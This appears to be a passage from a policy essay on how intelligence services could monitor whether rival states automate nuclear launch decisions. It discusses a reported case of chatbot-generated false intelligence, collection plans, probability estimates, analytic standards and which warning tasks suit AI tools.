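CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. It also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government system, according to Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst with discovering that AI had produced the report. This is probably a misreading, because the other summaries describe the analyst as the one who used the chatbot.

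The Pentagon neither confirmed nor denied the story. A defence official quoted in Europa Press' *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia* (2026) declined to discuss specific intelligence reports but said the department was committed to "rigorous verification". Central Command, which runs American forces in the Middle East, did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Beijing had not responded when Europa Press published its story on 19 September. Chinese experts quoted by Feng called for cooperation on AI safety and for checking information against several sources.

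All these accounts depend on CNN's reporting, so they count as one item of evidence. One of CNN's sources said the false report "almost started a war", which may be an exaggeration, since China might have responded to a boarding with only a diplomatic protest. Even on a cautious reading, a search for nuclear weapon parts nearly led to a confrontation between two nuclear-armed states.

AI made the mistake harder to notice because the report looked like any other. Its readers might have assumed that an experienced analyst had weighed the public and secret sources separately, but a chatbot had merged them. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former air force intelligence officer who now studies wargames at Stanford, told Keating that bad analysts have always hidden the uncertainty in their data. She said AI makes it much easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from.

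The same thing could happen in a search for signs of automated nuclear launch. An analyst might ask a chatbot whether a rival's contracts and crew numbers suggest automation and receive a fluent but wrong answer. If she put that answer in a standard report, a minister would have no reason to suspect that it was weaker than the other reports he receives. One analyst with a chatbot can produce in minutes the kind of doubtful reports that RYaN needed many officers to supply to Moscow.

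People stopped the operation against the ship, which is some evidence that human review works. But they had time to go back to the original intelligence, and the ship was not about to attack anyone. Leaders with a launch-on-warning posture might have neither advantage. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* also cites CNN's sources as saying that similar errors had happened before and that the armed forces had no common rules for catching them.

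### Hidden and feigned automation

The KGB and the American analyst misled themselves, but a rival may also try to mislead observers. A state that wants to hide automated launch can leave the visible parts of its old system in place. Crews can keep reporting for duty and practising with the old manual, even though new software can send a valid order without them. The state can buy that software under the label of decision support and install it during routine maintenance. An observer who counts crews and watches drills would be falsely reassured.

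A state that wants to frighten its rivals can feign automation. It might let them intercept a message about a new automatic mode, or hold an exercise in which crews sit idle while hidden officers send the orders. Nikita Khrushchev used a similar bluff during the missile gap, when he boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". This helped make inflated American estimates of the Soviet arsenal believable.

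Strong evidence becomes much weaker if it could be a bluff. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance of seeing an exercise without crews if a state has automated launch and a 2 per cent chance if it does not. The likelihood ratio is 30, so seeing the exercise would raise the estimated probability that the state has automated launch from 2 to 38 per cent. Suppose also that one in ten states without automation would stage such an exercise to frighten others. The chance of seeing it without automation rises to about 12 per cent, the likelihood ratio falls to about 5, and the exercise raises the estimate only from 2 to 9 per cent.

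One way to judge a suspicious sign is to ask how hard it would be to fake. A state can easily claim in a speech that it has automated its missile launches. Disbanding its launch crews as a bluff would be much harder, because it would still need them to fire the missiles. A state that has automated its launches could hide this by keeping unnecessary crews, which is easier than bluffing by disbanding them, so the disappearance of crews is better evidence for automation than their presence is against it.

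A successful bluff can still be dangerous. If a rival believes the bluff, it may put its own forces on alert or automate them, leaving the bluffing state to face a real version of the system it only pretended to have.

### When the target knows the indicators

An indicator usually loses value once its target learns of it. In 1995, American satellites photographed India preparing for a nuclear test, and the American ambassador showed Indian officials some of the evidence to persuade them to stop. India did not test that year, but its engineers learned what had given them away. In 1998, they worked at night and moved equipment back before the satellites passed, and the tests in May surprised American intelligence.

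A government that suspects a rival of automating nuclear launch must decide whether to reveal its evidence. If it accuses the rival privately, the rival may stop, but it may also learn what to hide. Staying silent protects the source of the evidence but does nothing to stop the rival. The indicators most likely to remain useful after disclosure are those that are hard to change. For example, a state could easily stop publishing articles about unattended command posts, but would find it harder to disguise a new network of sensors and antennas.

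Knowing a rival's indicators can also help a state avoid frightening that rival. Western governments learned from Gordievsky that some Soviet officials took the possibility of a surprise attack seriously. A government that knows its exercises are on a rival's list can announce them in advance or leave out the steps most likely to cause alarm, which it could not do if the rival kept every indicator secret.

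### Spying on nuclear command

The best evidence of automation would come from inside the computers that carry nuclear orders, but breaking into them is also the most dangerous way to get it. It could lead to escalation in four steps:

1. An intelligence service secretly enters a rival's NC3 network to learn whether people still approve launches.
2. The rival finds the intruder's software but can't tell whether it was meant only to copy data.
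3. The rival's leaders consider the worst case, in which the software would block their orders or blind their radars during an attack.
4. They disperse their missiles, let officers fire without further orders, or prepare to launch before they lose control.

Spying on a computer system and sabotaging it require much the same access. An intruder who can read a system may later be able to change or disable it, and even software meant only to copy data could accidentally cause a failure. The political scientist Ben Buchanan calls this a "cybersecurity dilemma", in which one state's attempt to protect itself by gathering information looks threatening to another.

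Leaders can interpret spying this way. In his March 1981 speech, Andropov described Western intelligence operations against the Soviet Union as an "integral part" of preparations for war. He was speaking about intelligence in general, so he would probably have reacted more strongly to an intruder in the nuclear command system.

An intelligence service that breaks into a rival's military networks may reach nuclear command by accident, since conventional and nuclear forces share many of them. The intrusion would be most dangerous in a crisis, when the service would most want the information. The rival might even automate its launch system for fear that an intrusion would cut it off from its forces, in which case the monitoring would have helped cause the automation it was meant to detect.

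### The case for monitoring

A government that stops monitoring still has to decide how dangerous its rival is. If military planners don't know whether the rival has automated its nuclear launch, they may assume the worst, because underestimating the danger could be fatal. They might adopt launch on warning or automate their own forces in response to a system that does not exist.

The missile gap supports this argument. The United States overestimated Soviet forces partly because it could see so little of them, and satellite photographs then corrected most of the error. Both countries later recognised that they could benefit from being watched, and in their 1972 treaty on missile defences they promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and other technical means of checking compliance.

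RYaN also offers some support for the idea that intelligence can reassure. East Germany had agents inside NATO, and according to Fischer their reports contradicted the Soviet belief that the alliance was inherently aggressive. Better use of those reports might have reassured Moscow. The KGB's mistake was to collect evidence for one frightening explanation without fairly testing the alternatives, so less spying on NATO would not necessarily have made Soviet leaders feel safer.

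The defence is convincing for satellite images, public documents and human sources who can explain a government's intentions. It is much weaker for breaking into nuclear command networks, where discovery could trigger the launch that the intruder was trying to prevent. An intelligence service would need to expect very valuable information to justify that risk, especially in a crisis.

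## How can intelligence services monitor systematically?

Much of the evidence of whether a rival has automated its nuclear launch is in tenders, satellite images, intercepted messages and conversations, and collecting it is safer than breaking into the rival's command network. But different people will come across different pieces, and perhaps none of them will realise what their piece means. Systematic monitoring means deciding in advance who will look for each sign, how often, and whom they will tell.

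Planning starts with a question that a leader needs answered. The U.S. Army's *ATP 2-01* (2014), a manual on planning intelligence collection, connects each question to indicators, and each indicator to "specific information requirements", the narrow facts that collectors can find. If the question is whether a state has given a machine the power to launch nuclear weapons, one indicator is a new link from its warning sensors to its missile units. The facts to collect would include which command post receives the data, what the messages contain and whether an officer has to act on them.

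### A collection plan

A collection plan gives every indicator a means of collection, an owner, a review date and a rule for reporting. Part of one might look like this:

| What to look for | Means | Owner | Search and review | Report when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenders for software linking warning data to a missile command post | Open sources | Procurement analyst | Search weekly, review in March and September | The same day, if a tender names a missile unit |
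| New antennas or cable trenches at command posts | Satellite images | Imagery analyst | Search monthly, review each January | Within a week, if work starts at two or more posts |
| Launch drills with no messages from a staffed post | Intercepted communications | Signals analyst | Search and review after every large exercise | At once |
| Changes in what launch officers must approve | Human sources | Officer who handles the sources | Ask at each safe meeting, review each June | At once if the source has seen the procedure, otherwise after a second source confirms it |
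| Fewer places at schools for launch officers | Open sources | Personnel analyst | Search and review each academic year | In the quarterly summary |

The owner is one named person, because members of a team can each assume that someone else is looking. The owner records every search, including those that find nothing. The reporting rule specifies who is told about an observation. The government then responds according to the alarm levels it has already agreed.

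Human sources are the best way to learn whether an officer can really refuse an order, but they are slow and scarce. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, has officers in more than 140 countries, according to its director, Lieutenant General James Adams. But very few people anywhere know how a nuclear order becomes valid.

The plan also has to fit the number of staff. Forty indicators for each of nine nuclear-armed states would require 360 searches. If each took two hours a week, they would occupy about 19 full-time analysts, not counting the time needed to assess the results. A service can reduce the work by searching less often in states with little motive to automate.

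### One tender, from discovery to report

This invented example follows the first indicator in the table through a whole cycle.

1. On 2 March, a program that searches procurement websites flags a tender from a missile force. The force wants software that will send early-warning data to a brigade command post within two seconds.
2. The procurement analyst reads the tender in the original language and saves a copy in case the page disappears. She enters it in the team's chronology under 24 February, the day the missile force published it.
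3. Two news sites and a think tank have reported a "nuclear AI system". She finds that all three relied on this tender, so she records one item of evidence instead of four.
4. A software engineer reads the technical requirements. They include 12 operator screens and an audible alarm, but no connection to launch equipment. People will probably read the data, though a later contract could add a connection.
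5. One team argues that the state is automating launch. Another argues that it wants its mobile launchers to scatter sooner. Both write down what they expect to see in the summer exercise.
6. The collection manager asks for satellite images and intercepted messages from that exercise, and for any human source who knows the command post's procedures.
7. After the exercise, the teams revise their estimate, report it and set a date for the next review.

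At step 5, the teams agree that such a tender would have a 30 per cent chance of appearing if the state was automating launch and 15 per cent if it was not. The likelihood ratio is 2, which raises a starting estimate of 2 per cent to about 4 per cent. On the alarm levels used earlier, this is high enough to justify collecting more information but just below the threshold for asking the other government privately.

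In June, satellite images show launchers leaving their garages after a simulated alarm, then waiting. Intercepted messages show that a staffed post sent an order before the countdown began. A state with automated launch might stage the same drill to hide the automation, so the teams give this result a 20 per cent chance if launch is automated and 80 per cent if it is not. Their estimate of the chance that launch is automated falls to about 1 per cent.

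The minister's report says that the missile force is probably getting faster warning so that its launchers can escape an attack. It puts the remaining chance of automated launch at 1 per cent and notes that no human source has confirmed the procedure. The procurement analyst sets her next review for September, when the supplier is due to deliver, and records a 70 per cent chance that a second brigade will issue a similar tender within a year.

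### Checking the analysts

Separate teams help only if the service chooses them well. In 1976 the CIA's director let a group of outside hardliners, known as Team B, reassess the evidence on Soviet forces. The group found no sign of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines by means other than sound, but suggested that the Soviet Union might have deployed one anyway. Many of its other claims also proved exaggerated. It would be safer to assign analysts to each hypothesis regardless of their own views, give both teams the same evidence, and swap the roles at the next review.

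The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, already requires analysts to trace their claims. Its *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* covers finished reports across those agencies. As *Show Your Work* explains, an analyst must give a source whenever a judgement depends on it, even without quoting it, and should cite "the most original source" available in usable form. A chatbot's summary is not an original source, so following this rule would have required the analyst who asked a chatbot about the Chinese ship's cargo to go back to the intercepted signals.

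Analysts must also describe how good their sources are. ODNI's directive on analytic standards, *ICD 203*, lists factors that include a source's access, motives and possible bias, the age of the information and the chance of deception. It separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for that judgement. Two analysts might both give automated launch a 4 per cent chance, one based on a single procurement tender and the other on years of intercepted messages. The first estimate is likely to change much more when new evidence arrives.

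This requirement grew out of a failure in the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, which used confidence language without explaining it, according to the National Intelligence University. In 2004 Congress ordered checks on whether reports properly express uncertainty, and the 2007 version of the directive required analysts to explain the basis for their confidence. Such a rule makes weak evidence easier to see, but leaders can still ignore the caveats.

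Recorded probabilities let a service check its analysts later. A common measure is the Brier score, which is the average of this quantity over many forecasts:

(probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and a lower score is better. The forecast of a second tender would score 0.09 if the tender appeared and 0.49 if it did not. When events are rare, someone who forecasts the base rate every time will score well without any skill, so a service should compare its analysts' scores with the score that rule would get.

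Indicators also become less useful over time. Suppose that a missile force's tender for AI software once had a 40 per cent chance of appearing if the state was automating launch and 10 per cent if it was not. Once nearly every force buys such software, the figures might be 95 and 80 per cent, which would reduce the likelihood ratio from 4 to about 1.2. The owner should then retire the indicator or narrow it, for example to software that connects to launch equipment. The old records are still worth keeping because they show what was normal.

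How often to review an indicator depends on how quickly its subject changes. According to ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), both sides in Ukraine have devised new measures and countermeasures for uncrewed weapons within weeks. A yearly review would be far too slow for a list of battlefield drone tactics, but it may be enough for the law on who can order a nuclear launch.

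Intelligence services need technical experts because suppliers exaggerate and tenders are vague. An engineer can ask what data a program would learn from, where it would run and whether its output is a picture on a screen or a command to another machine. IFP wants the agencies to hire private AI specialists under contract. These specialists would know what current models can do, but some might profit if Chinese AI looked threatening. An intelligence service should ask about such interests and pair each specialist with someone who understands missile command.

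### The American threat assessment

In their 2026 assessment, US intelligence agencies call AI "a defining technology for the 21st century" and say that humans must keep control of it. They think it could help design weapons, support cyber operations and make uncrewed vehicles more autonomous. They describe China as the most capable competitor, aiming to overtake the United States as the global leader by 2030. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) notes that the assessment covers AI in combat and economic competition but leaves out disinformation.

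The AI section of ODNI's assessment does not mention nuclear command. The most relevant passage is in the section on weapons of mass destruction, where ODNI acknowledges that dual-use technologies make it harder for the agencies to detect new weapons programmes and follow their progress. The omission is weak evidence of what the agencies know, because the assessment is public and mainly covers threats in the coming year, and they could discuss nuclear command in a classified briefing.

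### A new centre or stronger agencies?

IFP proposes a joint organisation in which staff from the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, would work in one place on Chinese technology. They would share leadership and computer systems, and collect intelligence on Chinese regulators, laboratory executives, leading researchers and chip companies. Analysts of Chinese technology across the agencies would have access to all the raw intercepts and reports from human sources on these targets. Their tasks would include warning when Chinese AI development posed an imminent risk.

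Wide access would let one analyst see a tender, an intercepted call and a human report together, the combination that made the invented tender understandable. But it also makes leaks more likely. In 2023 an American airman posted secret documents on the chat platform Discord, including many he did not need for his job. IFP's organisation would also cover only China. Russia has the strongest history of automating nuclear retaliation, so a service that put its best AI analysts on Chinese companies might miss the more worrying case.

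In April, RAND published a different plan by Frelinger and Mueller (2026), *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They argue that an all-out race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, would be dangerous for the United States. They propose making the American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. According to *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), a review on an anonymous blog, the paper also proposes a National Intelligence Center for AI to monitor rivals' AI development and identify destabilising uses, and a Strategic AI Response Agency to speed up countermeasures. RAND's summary does not mention a new intelligence body.

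The reviewer thinks the paper contradicts itself by arguing that states probably cannot reliably tell when a rival is close to AGI, but that the centre will notice dangerous uses of AI in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that rivals' progress towards superintelligence is hard to observe reliably. But detecting a military use is different from detecting a general level of ability. A military use needs a buyer, equipment and trained users, all of which may leave traces even if the model is secret. The reviewer's objection is much stronger for a software change inside an existing command post.

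A new centre would be clearly responsible for the problem and have its own budget and a career path for technical analysts, who might otherwise be a small minority in every agency. The reviewer replies that new defence bodies tend to add layers of coordination, duplicate existing work and slow decisions. A centre set up to find one threat also has an incentive to keep finding it. The KGB's project to detect a nuclear attack became harder to stop once it had its own division.

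Another approach is to strengthen the existing agencies. *AI and the Future of National Intelligence*, a chapter of a 2021 report by NSCAI, a commission Congress set up, recommends more technically skilled analysts, faster security clearances and one official to coordinate intelligence collection on emerging technology. IFP also proposes giving the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year and making it the government's main source of AI expertise. Intelligence agencies could then ask its staff to judge technical claims without each hiring a full team.

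A small joint team inside the existing agencies seems better for monitoring nuclear command than a new agency. The specialists on Russian and Chinese missiles already work there, and the team could start within months. It would need authority to request satellite images and intercepts, and a closing date that would apply unless someone made the case for continuing. A separate centre would make more sense if AI came to affect so many kinds of weapon that no existing office could follow them all.

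Public plans outside the United States are less specific. Britain has an AI Security Institute that tests advanced models and could advise its intelligence services. RAND Europe (2025) examined whether Europe is prepared for AGI, a much broader question than monitoring nuclear command. The European Union has no spy agency, and its intelligence analysts rely heavily on what member states share. China publishes little about how it monitors other countries' military AI, though its armed forces have sought software to predict political unrest abroad. Balakrishnan and colleagues thought a Chinese AI warning system might be coming, but did not identify one.

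### Which warning tasks suit AI?

American intelligence agencies already use AI to handle material that people do not have time to review. In GovCIO Media's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China*, William Adkins of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, says the agency does not have enough people to go through all its data. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, wants access to every available model but says none can replace an analyst's creative thinking.

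The best study of AI for this work is a 2025 report by Balakrishnan and colleagues for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, and Britain's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security. They reviewed existing systems and interviewed officials, academics and company representatives in both countries.

| Task | How far ahead | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking many signs of conflict at once | Continuous | Among the two most promising uses |
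| Suggesting what could follow a sudden shock | Right after the event | Among the two most promising uses |
| Locating troops and predicting their next move | Days to weeks | Useful in small, closely watched areas |
| Forecasting the result of an expected event, such as an election | Months | Useful with good data |
| Scoring countries for their risk of instability | Years | Possible, but often adds little to what experts know |
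| Predicting the moment a war begins | Any | Unsuitable |
| Predicting one leader's decision | Any | Very difficult, even with secret intelligence |

The study compares this to watching dry wood pile up in a forest without knowing when someone will strike a match. Weather forecasters can predict a cyclone because it develops from ordinary storms, on which they have plenty of data. Rare political events lack such data, and their causes differ between countries. For example, stability depends more on bread subsidies in Egypt and more on oil in Nigeria.

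For monitoring nuclear automation, AI is best suited to searching and translating tenders, comparing new manuals with old ones and flagging unusual construction. It is poorly suited to judging whether a leader has secretly handed over launch authority because, although models have improved greatly since April 2025, there are no past cases of automated launch for them to learn from.

Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest testing whether models could have predicted Pearl Harbor or the September 11 attacks from the evidence available beforehand. A language model would probably pass too easily, because its training data includes histories of both. A fairer test would use events that took place after the model's training ended.

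One proposal for Britain and the United States has three phases. The first would gather and label data on past conflicts, the second would give analysts several models to compare, and the third would combine everything in one simulation. The proposal estimates that the first phase might need 40 to 300 people and $10–60 million a year, and the second about 1,200 people and $240–460 million a year, based on the costs of new American military space organisations. The first phase would probably be the most useful for monitoring nuclear command, because shared, dated records would help human analysts even if the simulation never worked.

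NSCAI went further in 2021 and recommended running all available data through AI systems before people review it. This could hide an error before anyone sees the original data, as nearly happened with the Chinese ship. A safer rule would let AI choose what an analyst reads first but require the analyst to open the original before reporting it.

Relying on one supplier is another risk. According to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, Anthropic was the first company to put leading models on classified American networks. In 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. A warning team that had built its searches around one company's model could suddenly lose them in a similar dispute.

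### What outsiders can monitor

Independent researchers can do much of the open-source work in a collection plan. They can read budgets, official testimony, laws, technical journals, company accounts and job advertisements, and buy commercial satellite images. These sources let them follow national AI capacity best, conventional forces less well, and nuclear launch authority least well.

Outside researchers have some advantages over intelligence services. They can publish their evidence, so specialists in several countries can correct a translation or recognise equipment. A government can also cite their findings when it questions a rival, without exposing a spy. But their sources can disappear. China's military tenders have gone offline, and in March 2025 the US government temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to some commercial satellite images. Researchers should save dated copies of everything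 they use.

A small group could start by tracking ten indicators in two or three countries. It could publish a short update every quarter that includes searches that found nothing and forecasts with probabilities that readers can score later.

Such a group might have found the invented tender as quickly as an intelligence service did, and an engineer among its members would have noticed the operator screens. Commercial images might have shown the launchers waiting outside their garages. But the group would have had less reason to lower its estimate, because it would not have had the intercepted order from the staffed post.
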